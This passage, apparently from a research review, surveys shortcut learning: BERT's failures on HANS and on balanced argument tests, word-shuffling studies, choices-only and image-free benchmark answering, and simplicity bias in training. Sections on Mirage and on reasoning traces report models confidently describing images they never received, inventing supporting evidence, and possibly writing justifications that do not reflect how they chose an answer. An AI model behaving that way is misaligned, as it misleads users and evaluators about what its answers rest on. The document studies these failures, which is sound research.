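Few training pairs in MultiNLI contradict these rules. The lexical overlap rule gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong answer for 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network could learn to treat such pairs as contradictions and apply the rule to the rest.

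The team generated the 30,000 pairs in their test set, HANS, from 30 sentence templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong one for the rest. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%. The team trained four networks on MultiNLI, and all four were nearly always right on the pairs where the rules work, but their accuracy on the other pairs was below 10% in most cases.

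One of the four was BERT, a transformer that first learns from a large body of text by filling in missing words. It scored 84% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, but its results on HANS varied by type of sentence:

| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge called the lawyer. | The lawyer called the judge. | 0% |
| The actor and the doctor saw the artist. | The actor saw the doctor. | 39% |
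| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. | The doctor resigned. | 49% |
| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 0% |

A network that was guessing on a two-way choice would be right about half the time, so BERT's score of 0% suggests that it followed a rule. Untrained people found HANS hard too, scoring 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the untrained participants did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so they probably weren't following the same rule.

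HANS is a cue-conflict test, in which the shared words point to one answer and the grammar points to the other. When the subject and object changed places, the grammar had no visible influence on BERT's answers. A strict overlap rule, by which a premise entails any hypothesis made entirely of its words, can't explain BERT's 84% on ordinary pairs, because only about 2,400 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs (0.6%) have such a hypothesis. A looser rule, by which more shared words make entailment more likely, would apply to many more pairs, but HANS does not measure how much BERT relies on it for ordinary pairs.

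SPINN, another of the four networks, receives a parse tree with each sentence, so it already has the output of the first stage. It did the best of the four on the subsequence pairs but still did poorly. It evidently did not use the parse as an engineer would.

#### Adding the missing examples

McCoy and his colleagues then added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%. The retrained networks generally did very well on HANS, except for one that can't represent word order, which still failed where order mattered. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could therefore learn to make these distinctions, but the original training data had not required it to. The team thinks BERT probably already encoded subjects and objects before the retraining.

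The networks might have memorised the templates, so the team repeated the experiment with some templates left out of the extra training. BERT did well on unfamiliar sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably". But when the only passive sentences in its extra training were ones that did not entail the hypothesis, it scored 0% on passives that did. It had apparently replaced one crude rule with another, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

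### The argument test

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, investigated a result that seemed too good. In the argument reasoning comprehension task, a system receives a claim and a reason and must choose which of two warrants, or assumptions, allows the reason to support the claim. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, which would make the reason support the opposite claim.

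The best of BERT's 20 training runs scored 77%, three points below untrained people. The median was 71%, and five runs failed to learn the task. Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the knowledge of search engines and monopolies that such questions require, so they looked for words that predicted the right warrant.

The strongest clue was "not". Niven and Kao define a clue's coverage, ξ, as the share of items in which it appears in one warrant but not the other. Its productivity, π, is the share of those items in which the warrant containing it is right. For "not", ξ is 0.64 and π is 0.61 over the whole dataset. A system that picked the warrant with "not" whenever only one contained it, and guessed otherwise, would score ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2 on average, or about 57%. In the test set, where π is only 0.52, the same strategy would score about 52%. BERT must therefore have used other clues besides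 "not" to get its result.

A partial-input test supports this. Given only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason, BERT scored 71% in its best run, six points below its best run with the full input. Niven and Kao account for those six points by adding the gain from including the reason (four points) to the gain from including the claim (two). That explanation is less convincing, because it adds differences between the best runs of separate experiments.

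Their strongest evidence comes from balancing the test set. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became the right one. Each word in the warrants then occurred equally often in right and wrong answers. A system that ignores the claim gives the same answer to both copies, so it scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50% on the balanced set and reached 53% at best.

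Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems close to right for the networks they trained, since judging an argument requires sensitivity to its content. But they trained BERT on only 1,210 arguments, so the result doesn't show what it might have learned from more.

### Shuffled sentences

If a network parses its input, scrambling the words should sharply reduce its accuracy. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested this with BERT and two similar networks, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on six tasks with two possible answers. They kept only examples that a network had classified correctly and balanced the two answers, so accuracy started at 100% and chance was 50%. They then shuffled the words of one sentence and left the rest of the input unchanged.

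| Task | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% |
| Does the text entail the sentence? (RTE) | 75.7% |
| Are the two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% |
| Are the two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 83.9% |
| Is the review positive or negative? (SST-2) | 84.0% |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% |

The networks trained to judge grammar fell to chance, so this kind of network can use word order when the task requires it. On the other five tasks, most answers stayed the same. For film reviews, this is because "thrilling" indicates a positive review wherever it appears. For duplicate questions, a network can check whether the same words appear in both. Swapping two nouns, which often changes the meaning but keeps the sentence grammatical, also left most answers on these five tasks unchanged.

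*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) shuffled the words within both the premise and the hypothesis so that no word kept its place. It made 100 shuffled versions of each pair and tested several networks trained on MultiNLI. RoBERTa gave the right label to at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of the pairs, although it classified only 90.6% of the unshuffled pairs correctly. We can learn little from this result, because a system that guessed at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

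A more informative figure is RoBERTa's average accuracy on shuffled versions of the pairs it had classified correctly in their normal order, which was 71%. Older kinds of network scored higher, up to 84%. A network that ignored word order completely would have scored 100%, so word order did affect RoBERTa's answers, though not most of them. The results for Chinese were similar.

Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle then fell from 98% to 33%, with no loss of accuracy on normal pairs. RoBERTa could distinguish scrambled sentences from normal ones, but ordinary training hadn't penalized it for treating them alike.

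#### Can the order be inferred from the words?

These results don't prove that the networks ignore grammar, because a network might put the words back in order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is usually possible, since the words of an English sentence can rarely be rearranged to mean something substantially different.

They tested this with GPT-2, a language model that estimates how probable each word is after the words before it. Their method starts with the words in random order, cuts the sentence into a few pieces and rearranges them. It keeps a new order if GPT-2 gives it a higher probability, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. Shuffling the words lowered the networks' accuracy on nearly all the tasks they tried, but accuracy fell little or not at all when they first used this method to put the shuffled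 words into a likely order.

A network that gives the right answer for a shuffled sentence may therefore have ignored word order or worked out the original order. BERT's failure on all the HANS pairs that swap subject and object is better evidence, because both versions are grammatical and plausible, and only word order shows who did what to whom.

Another reply is that people can also make sense of scrambled language. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) compares the tolerance of language models with people's ability to read words whose letters are out of order, but that is a much milder disturbance than scrambling the words of a sentence. Sinha and his co-workers tested people more directly by giving two experts 200 shuffled pairs. One labelled 58% correctly, where chance is 33%, so at least that expert could recover a good deal from scrambled sentences. The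 other labelled 38% correctly. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 correctly, but the team had chosen the pairs for that reason, so the comparison exaggerates its advantage.

### How later models do

All these experiments used models that are small by current standards, most of them trained on a single dataset for a single task. BERT still fails when trained this way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that its accuracy on the HANS pairs designed to defeat the three rules was 10% for lexical overlap, 1% for subsequence and 5% for constituent. The best corrective training method that kept BERT accurate on entailed pairs raised these figures to 55%, 19% and 35%.

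Near-zero scores are no longer the rule for large models. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on HANS pairs using written instructions, without special training on MultiNLI. Each cell below gives accuracy on entailed pairs, then on non-entailed pairs.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% / 100% | 96% / 74% | 97% / 80% |
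| Gemini-Pro | 81% / 98% | 89% / 49% | 78% / 47% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 99% / 42% | 100% / 6% | 96% / 1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 54% / 96% | 58% / 74% | 49% / 76% |

GPT-4 averages about 90%, better than the untrained people in the original study but worse than the linguists. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 still behaves much like BERT on two of the three rules. Mistral makes the opposite mistake and rejects many hypotheses that do follow, so its scores on non-entailed pairs make it look better than it is.

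The results also depend on the prompt. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, its accuracy rose to 94% on the non-entailed constituent pairs but fell to 61% on the subsequence pairs. The largest Llama 2 model labelled almost everything as entailment when given three worked examples, but not without them.

Yuan and his co-workers also tested whether negation still acts as a clue. When they added an irrelevant truth, such as "and green is not red", to the end of ordinary hypotheses, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. Some of that drop probably happened because the sentences were strange, since repeated padding without negation, such as "and red is red", lowered its accuracy to 67%.

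Smaller models of 2025 and 2026 still score poorly on HANS. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 with one billion weights scored 52%, barely above chance. Amplifying some of its internal components that process syntax raised this only to 55%. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA model and a Qwen model trained on a small part of MultiNLI got 39% and 45% of the non-entailed pairs right. Both scores are well above BERT's but below chance.

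Giving a model the output of a stage engineers would build doesn't reliably help. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) added explicit representations of sentence meaning to language models' input. This improved their results on HANS, but mainly because the representations exaggerated surface differences between the sentences. The models then tended to answer "non-entailment" even for simple pairs where the hypothesis followed from the premise.

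There seem to be no published HANS scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence comes from syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared models' answers with both the logical validity of each argument and the believability of its conclusion. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. Some small Llama models' answers matched believability more often than validity. The best models can evidently follow the form of an argument when plausibility is an unreliable guide, so BERT's failures are a poor basis for predicting how they will behave. But the syllogisms don't test the same rules as HANS.

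Niven and Kao's finding that BERT falls to chance on their balanced arguments still holds. There seems to be no published score on those arguments for any recent model, so it remains unknown whether current models would also fall to chance.

The hypothesis-only results still hold because the datasets they describe have not changed. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that a small transformer beat chance on SNLI without the premise, but the paper gives its accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another, so neither figure is reliable. Researchers have also applied this idea to large models by withholding the question from multiple-choice tests.

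Large models still tolerate scrambled text in at least some tasks. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether models could extract the answer to a competition mathematics problem from a written solution with its words shuffled. Accuracy stayed between 62% and 90%, but fell below 3% when random words replaced the originals. This task tests grammar less well than language inference does, because a model may be able to find the answer without understanding the sentences around it.

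Recent studies disagree about whether models put scrambled words back in order. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) compared models' internal activations for jumbled keywords and the corresponding normal text, and proposed that the models gradually infer the right arrangement. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested models on scrambled idioms from East Asian languages, which usually have only one accepted order. Models often explained an idiom's meaning correctly but failed to write it in the right order, a task people can often do. With a familiar idiom, a model may recognise the set of characters and recall the meaning without restoring the order.

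## How much can large models answer without the question or the image?

Large models have learned far more than the small classifiers that predicted inference labels from hypotheses alone, so their success on a partial-input test is harder to interpret. A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question may be exploiting an accidental pattern in the dataset, or it may have inferred the question. A model that answers an image question correctly without the image may be relying on general knowledge, memory of a published test, or the habits of the question writers.

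An engineer's system for answering questions about images would interpret the question, find the relevant part of the image and read off the answer. A model can't carry out the second stage without an image, but it may still do so when given one.

### Choosing an answer without the question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer choices from three multiple-choice tests and told them to use "any strategy necessary". They used 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). All the models did well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, where random guessing would get about 25%.

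Each model answered once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test when the question was present (the paper's introduction says 27), and in 15 when it was absent. Setting GPT-5 Mini to reason for longer raised its choices-only accuracy only slightly. Longer reasoning didn't help much with the full question either, so we can conclude little from this about choices-only answering in particular.

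On SuperGPQA, three of the models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) did nearly as well without the question as with it when they answered directly, so their scores with the question might come entirely from the answer choices. When they reasoned first, the gap widened noticeably, so at least part of their accuracy in that case depended on the question.

The choices contain more information than these models extracted. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the right answer from the choices alone, then tested it on unseen items. It got 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Without this training, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro.

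MMLU-Pro is a revision of MMLU for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote more wrong answers, raising the number of choices from four to ten. The extra choices lower the score from random guessing, but they seem to make the right answer easier to pick out. On a ten-choice version of MMMU-Pro, a test about images, the trained model got 51% without the question or the image. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model does not necessarily use such patterns in the choices when it has the question.

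### Working out what the question was

Balepur and colleagues argue that a model's success with only the answer choices is not always a flaw. Students with partial knowledge also rule out false statements and guess what the examiner had in mind. A model that infers the missing question and then answers it still uses much of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. In pipeline terms, it reconstructs a missing input and then carries out the later stages.

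To see how often this happens, one of the team sorted 180 reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer, from three models on ARC. A second member labelled 20 of them independently and agreed 93% of the time. Some traces relied on shallow cues, and in one the model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the choices, eliminated false choices, noticed what several choices had in common, or guessed what the question was. Shallow cues were more common in traces that led to wrong answers on ARC, but no strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU.

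When a trace contained a guessed question and ended in the right answer, the guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When the answer was wrong, the guess matched only 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU. None of the guesses repeated the original word for word, but the team can't rule out that the models' training data included the questions.

The match rates of 83% and 9% can't by themselves show whether inferring the question leads the model to the right answer. We would expect such a gap if it does, but the gap could also arise if the model picks its answer first. Suppose a model picks "refrigerator" because of some shallow cue and then makes up a question that "refrigerator" would answer. The made-up question will tend to resemble the real one if the pick happens to be right, and usually won't if the pick is wrong.

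The argument therefore depends on whether the traces are faithful, that is, whether they describe what actually led to the answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks:

- Most models gave the same answer with and without reasoning far more often than chance.
- GPT-5 could tell from a trace alone which answer the model had picked more than 90% of the time.
- When the team altered the choices in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the right answer, the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

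A model that chose its answer from a hidden cue and then wrote a plausible justification would also pass the first two checks. The third check is better, but it covers only conspicuous changes. The team itself calls the traces "soft evidence".

One of its examples shows how to find a shallow cue without trusting the model's reasoning trace. The question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the choices are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question, noting that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the team replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out. This is a single case, but the change in answer supports the explanation in the first trace.

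### Describing images that aren't there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked recent versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude 200 questions about images without supplying any images. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The models did this less often in the companies' own chat interfaces, perhaps because of added safeguards.

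These descriptions are also a reason for caution about the choices-only traces. A model can write a fluent account of reaching its answer from evidence it never had, so a trace that mentions an image or a question is weak evidence about where the answer came from.

The Stanford team then removed the images or videos from six benchmarks and retested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Averaged over the benchmarks, the four models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The medical benchmarks were especially easy to answer without images. The paper also claims that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. But elsewhere it reports that on MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 32% without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

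#### Guessing and assuming an image

The blind scores depend on what the model is told. In the team's "mirage-mode", the model gets the usual question and instructions, which refer to an image, but no image. In "guess-mode", the model is also told that the image has been removed and is asked for its best guess. GPT-5.1 did worse in guess-mode on all three benchmarks the team tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in guess-mode in 23 of the 30 subjects and better in five.

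Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model in mirage-mode draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told the image is missing. Naming the benchmark in the instructions also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which fits with the model having learned something about these particular tests. But the comparison of the two modes covers only GPT-5.1 and examines only its answers. Telling the model that the image was missing could also have changed how cautiously it reasoned, and the team acknowledges that it hasn't identified the mechanism.

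Test designers often remove questions that a model can answer without the image when asked to guess. This may leave many questions that the same model can answer without the image when it assumes it has been given one.

#### Allowing for chance

The share of accuracy kept is misleading when guessing is easy. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about X-rays and other scans. A model that answered 70% of these correctly with the images would get about 50% by guessing at random without them, and would appear to have kept about 71% of its accuracy.

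Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by subtracting the chance score c from both accuracies:

corrected share = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c).

In their audit of a vision-language model with 3 billion weights, the uncorrected share was 83% on a benchmark called BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. After correction, the shares were 27% and 66%, so the raw figures greatly understated how much the model depended on the image on BLINK. The same correction lowers some of the Mirage results. GPT-5.1 scored 48% on MMMU-Pro without images and 76% with them. With four choices per question, as in the version Asadi and his co-workers describe, its share falls from 63% to 45%, which is still high for a test meant to require images.

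### Knowledge and giveaways

A model can answer correctly without seeing the image or video by using what it already knows or regularities in the test. It can roughly answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" because refrigerators don't vary much in height. In VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos, more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2, so a model could get most of them right by always answering 2, without any knowledge of the world.

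To separate the two sources, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, split each benchmark into five parts. They trained a text-only model with 7 billion weights on the questions and answers in four parts, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each part. Any improvement over the model before this training must come from regularities it learned from the other questions. The scores are the average probability the model gave to the right choice or, for numerical questions, a measure of how close its answer was.

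| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |

The largest gains are on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions follow templates. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 cases where they appear, and bookcases are in none of their 42. The training didn't help on MMMU, a set of academic questions with images, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from earlier training. Blind scores on MMMU also rise with the size of the language model. MMStar serves as a control because its makers had already removed questions that models could answer blind.

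This method audits the test. In ordinary evaluation, a model doesn't see the answers to other questions in the test, but a model trained on similar questions can learn the same regularities. Brown and his colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them.

The training improved the model's use of the videos by more than the original benchmark could show. The team made a reduced benchmark by removing the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess from answer statistics. On the remaining questions, training raised the score by 17.4 points with the videos and 11.7 points without them.

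The chest X-ray result in *Mirage* is a stronger case of learning a test's regularities. Asadi and his co-workers trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. But the model had learned the question-writers' habits from 100,000 examples, an advantage the radiologists presumably lacked. The result shows that a model can learn to answer many of these questions without the images, but not that any of the larger models answers them that way.

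### Learning without images and answering with them

Ye and his co-workers tested what happens when a model gets no images during part of its training. They took Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 3 billion weights that could already process images, and trained it further on geometry problems by reinforcement learning. The model wrote five answers to each problem, and the training made the better-scoring ones more likely. They trained one version with the real diagrams, one with text descriptions of them, one with no image, and one with a plain grey canvas in place of each diagram.

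| Images during the extra training | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested without diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | 23.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Text descriptions | 17.1 points | 3.7 points |
| None | 13.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Grey canvases | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |

Before this training, the model scored 17.5% with the diagrams and 6.8% without them. Training with no image produced 57% of the gain that training with real diagrams did, and training with grey canvases produced 52%. In a larger model with 7 billion weights, grey canvases produced 78% of the gain, though this comes from a single run and the margin of error is 64% to 92%.

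Most of the improvement disappears when the models are tested without diagrams (second column), so they had not learned to ignore them. They must have learned something from the text that made them better at answering when they also had a diagram. Part of this could have been learning to present an answer in the expected form, but the two blind versions still got 51% and 54% of the full gain on problems where the untrained model had already given a readable answer.

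In a further test on coordinate plots, the model got better at reading the value of a point marked with an arrow, and training with grey canvases helped nearly as much as training with real diagrams. It got little or no better at finding a point by its name. This suggests that the extra training mostly improved the model's ability to read a location it was shown, and seldom its ability to find that location itself.

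Ye and colleagues tested blind training on problems designed to require a search. They made plots of labelled points with questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Thirty steps of training with real plots raised the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on crowded new plots from 42.5% to 74%, while training with grey canvases produced essentially no gain. When they kept the real plots but added text descriptions that gave the answer away, the average gain fell from 32 points to 12. How much a model can learn blind therefore depends on the problems, and the figure of more than half holds for one collection of geometry problems.

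### GPT-6 Astra with and without the media

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite of *Mirage*. Its benchmark has 522 questions about photographs and videos that most adults can answer from everyday experience, such as whether a car would fit between two others. People got 93.1% right. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% right with the photograph or video and 6.6% without it. In three attempts without it, the model answered only four questions correctly every time.

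Many of Astra's blind successes look like lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of a boat or behind it. A few questions contained clues to their answers. One asked what had created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing", and Astra correctly named a flash flood but invented supporting evidence. The blind score was higher for videos (11.7%) than for photographs (2.4%).

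These results don't necessarily mean that newer models depend more on images, because the two studies differ in other ways. The questions in Guo and colleagues' benchmark have no answer choices to compare, and the team excluded any that required specialised knowledge, which helps most on medical and academic tests. In the blind test, the model was also instructed not to guess and to admit when it lacked information. This discourages answering even more than guess-mode does, so the 6.6% probably understates how well Astra could do if it assumed an image was present.

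Even so, the effect in this cue-suppression test is large. Unless the instructions made a very large difference, Astra needed the media for most of the questions it got right. This is weak evidence about how it would handle a chest X-ray paired with a question that gives away the answer.

### Testing whether a model uses the image

Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly without the images and 80 with them. It may answer from the text whenever it can and use the image only for the rest, or it may use every image and reach the same answers that the text already suggested. The scores would be the same either way, so removing the images shows what the model can do without them but not how it uses them when they are available.

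In the Mirage study, Asadi and his co-workers removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without an image, which left about a quarter of the questions on each of three benchmarks. When given the images, the three models got 67% to 73% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions right. A model that ignored images would not be expected to improve so much on questions it had failed without them, so these models must use images for many of these questions.

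On the remaining MicroVQA questions, the models scored only 15% to 23%, about what random choice among five answers would give. They may have made little use of the microscope images, or they may have used them and misread them. The paper claims only that ordinary benchmarks often don't show whether models use images, not that models never use them.

A direct test keeps the question the same and changes the image so that a different answer becomes right. Ye and his co-workers built 600 such pairs from coordinate plots and counted a pair as solved only if the model answered correctly for both images. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most probable answer will give the same answer both times, so it solves none of the pairs. Before any extra training, the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-VL solved 77% of them, which shows that it used the images.

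The same method would work for the disputed benchmarks. Researchers could keep a question about a chest X-ray but substitute another patient's X-ray that changes the correct answer. If the model's answer changed to fit the new X-ray, the model would be using the image, even if it could have answered the original question without it. If the answer stayed the same, the model might be ignoring the image or failing to see the difference. To test for choices-only answering, researchers could keep the choices and change the question, much as Niven and Kao negated the claims in their argument test.

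A changed answer shows that the model uses the image, but may not show which stages lie between the image and the answer. The results on coordinate plots offer a hint. Reading the position of the lowest point seems to take two steps, identifying the point and then reading its coordinate. Ye and his co-workers trained one version of the model on the combined question, and another on questions that named the lowest point and asked only for its coordinate. They also trained both versions to identify points. On the combined question, the second version scored within about four points of the first, a difference that could be due to chance.

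We would expect this if the model learned the two steps separately and then joined them, as an engineer would. The evidence is only suggestive, because the questions that named the point also described it as the lowest, so the model could have learned to link that description directly to the coordinate.

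## Why does training settle on one strategy rather than another?

Strategies that give the same answers on the training data have the same training error, yet separately trained networks often come to rely on the same cues. Part of the reason is that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to how steeply the training error falls as that weight changes. Weights that carry a cue which quickly lowers the error therefore grow first. Once the error is low, the changes become small, and there is little pressure to learn anything else.

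### Two cues in a logistic regression

Logistic regression is the simplest example because it has no hidden layers. With two inputs, it computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts f into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)) that the label y is +1 rather than −1. Suppose the first input, x₁, is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of examples. The second, x₂, is 0.1 times the label, so its sign always matches the label, but its magnitude is ten times smaller than that of x₁. Both weights start at zero.

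The first step changes each weight by η/2 times the average of y·x, where η is the step size. For the first cue that average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so w₁ becomes 0.4η. For the second it is 0.1, so w₂ becomes 0.05η. Each cue's contribution to the output is its weight times its size, which is 0.4η for the first and 0.005η for the second. The first cue is less reliable but contributes 80 times as much, because the second cue's small size reduces both its gradient and its effect on the output.

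Longer training reverses this. With a step size of 1, w₁ reaches about 2 within about 20 steps, close to the value of 2.2 at which the first cue alone would give the right probabilities. The examples in which the first cue is wrong still have a high loss, so they keep increasing w₂. After about 1,000 steps the second cue's contribution overtakes the first's and accuracy jumps from 90% to 100%, so anyone who stopped training after 500 steps would have concluded that the model had learned a shortcut. With further training, w₁ settles near 1.1 and w₂ grows without limit.

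This outcome is an example of a general result that *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites as its starting point. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, a linear network ends up with the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Here that boundary ignores the first cue.

The second cue recovers only because the first is sometimes wrong. If both always agreed with the label, the gradient for w₂ would be a tenth of that for w₁ at every step, and the second cue would contribute a hundredth as much as the first however long training lasted. Both gradients would also shrink as training progressed, since each example's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right label.

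A deep network may behave differently from the logistic regression for several reasons. It often has to learn to compute a cue in its hidden layers before it can use it, and until then the cue has little influence on the gradient. Its weights also multiply one another. If a signal passes through weights u and v in turn, the gradient for u is proportional to v, so routes that are already strong grow faster. And a large network can memorise the examples in which the cue it relies on most fails, which removes the training signal that led the logistic regression to use the second cue.

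### Networks that stay with the simpler cue

Researchers call training's tendency to find simple rules *simplicity bias*. Shah and colleagues tested how strong this bias can be on artificial data, where they could define a cue's simplicity exactly, as the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. Each example had 50 cues, and every cue predicted the label perfectly. One cue needed only a single threshold to separate the classes. Each of the other 49 needed a boundary with four pieces, because the two classes alternated in five bands.

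To see which cues a trained network used, the team scrambled some of them by replacing their values with values from other examples. The network's accuracy fell to chance when the simple cue was scrambled, but neither its accuracy nor its confidence changed when all 49 complex cues were. The result was the same with 249 complex cues. Yet when the team removed the simple cue from the data, the same kind of network learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and classified perfectly.

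They found the same pattern in images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it had to rely on the photographs.

In these experiments the simple cue was as reliable as the complex ones, so networks could ignore the complex cues without losing accuracy on ordinary test data. The team therefore made the simple cue uninformative for a tenth of the examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, and gave the complex cues seven bands each. Small fully connected networks still used only the simple cue, and scored 94% to 95% on new data but 98% to nearly 100% on the training data. They had presumably memorised most of the exceptions, so learning the complex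 cues that explained them would have improved training accuracy very little.

#### Predictivity and availability

Cues can be easy to learn for reasons other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, the share of examples in which it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They built datasets with a core cue, whose predictivity was 0.9, and a shortcut that was never more predictive than that. They then amplified the shortcut, as if it were louder or repeated more often in the input.

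Because the two cues were correlated, even a perfect classifier would rely somewhat on the shortcut. The team subtracted this justified reliance from each network's actual reliance and called the remainder shortcut bias. Networks over-relied on a shortcut that had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times, and deeper networks did so more. Linear networks showed little bias, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

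The team also derived this contrast mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In the derivation, a is a cue's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, which grows with predictivity. After training, a linear network's preference does not depend on availability, but a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product aμ. For predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, μ is about 1.28 and 1.04, so amplifying the less predictive cue by a factor of about 1.24 would be enough to make the network prefer it. The derivation relies on several approximations and shows which cue the network prefers but not how strongly, so a shortcut barely above that threshold might have almost no effect.

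In images, a cue can be more available because it covers more pixels. Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. When the circle was larger, and so more available, the network over-relied on its colour even if the square's colour was more predictive. On photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each made the networks better at recognising birds on the wrong background.

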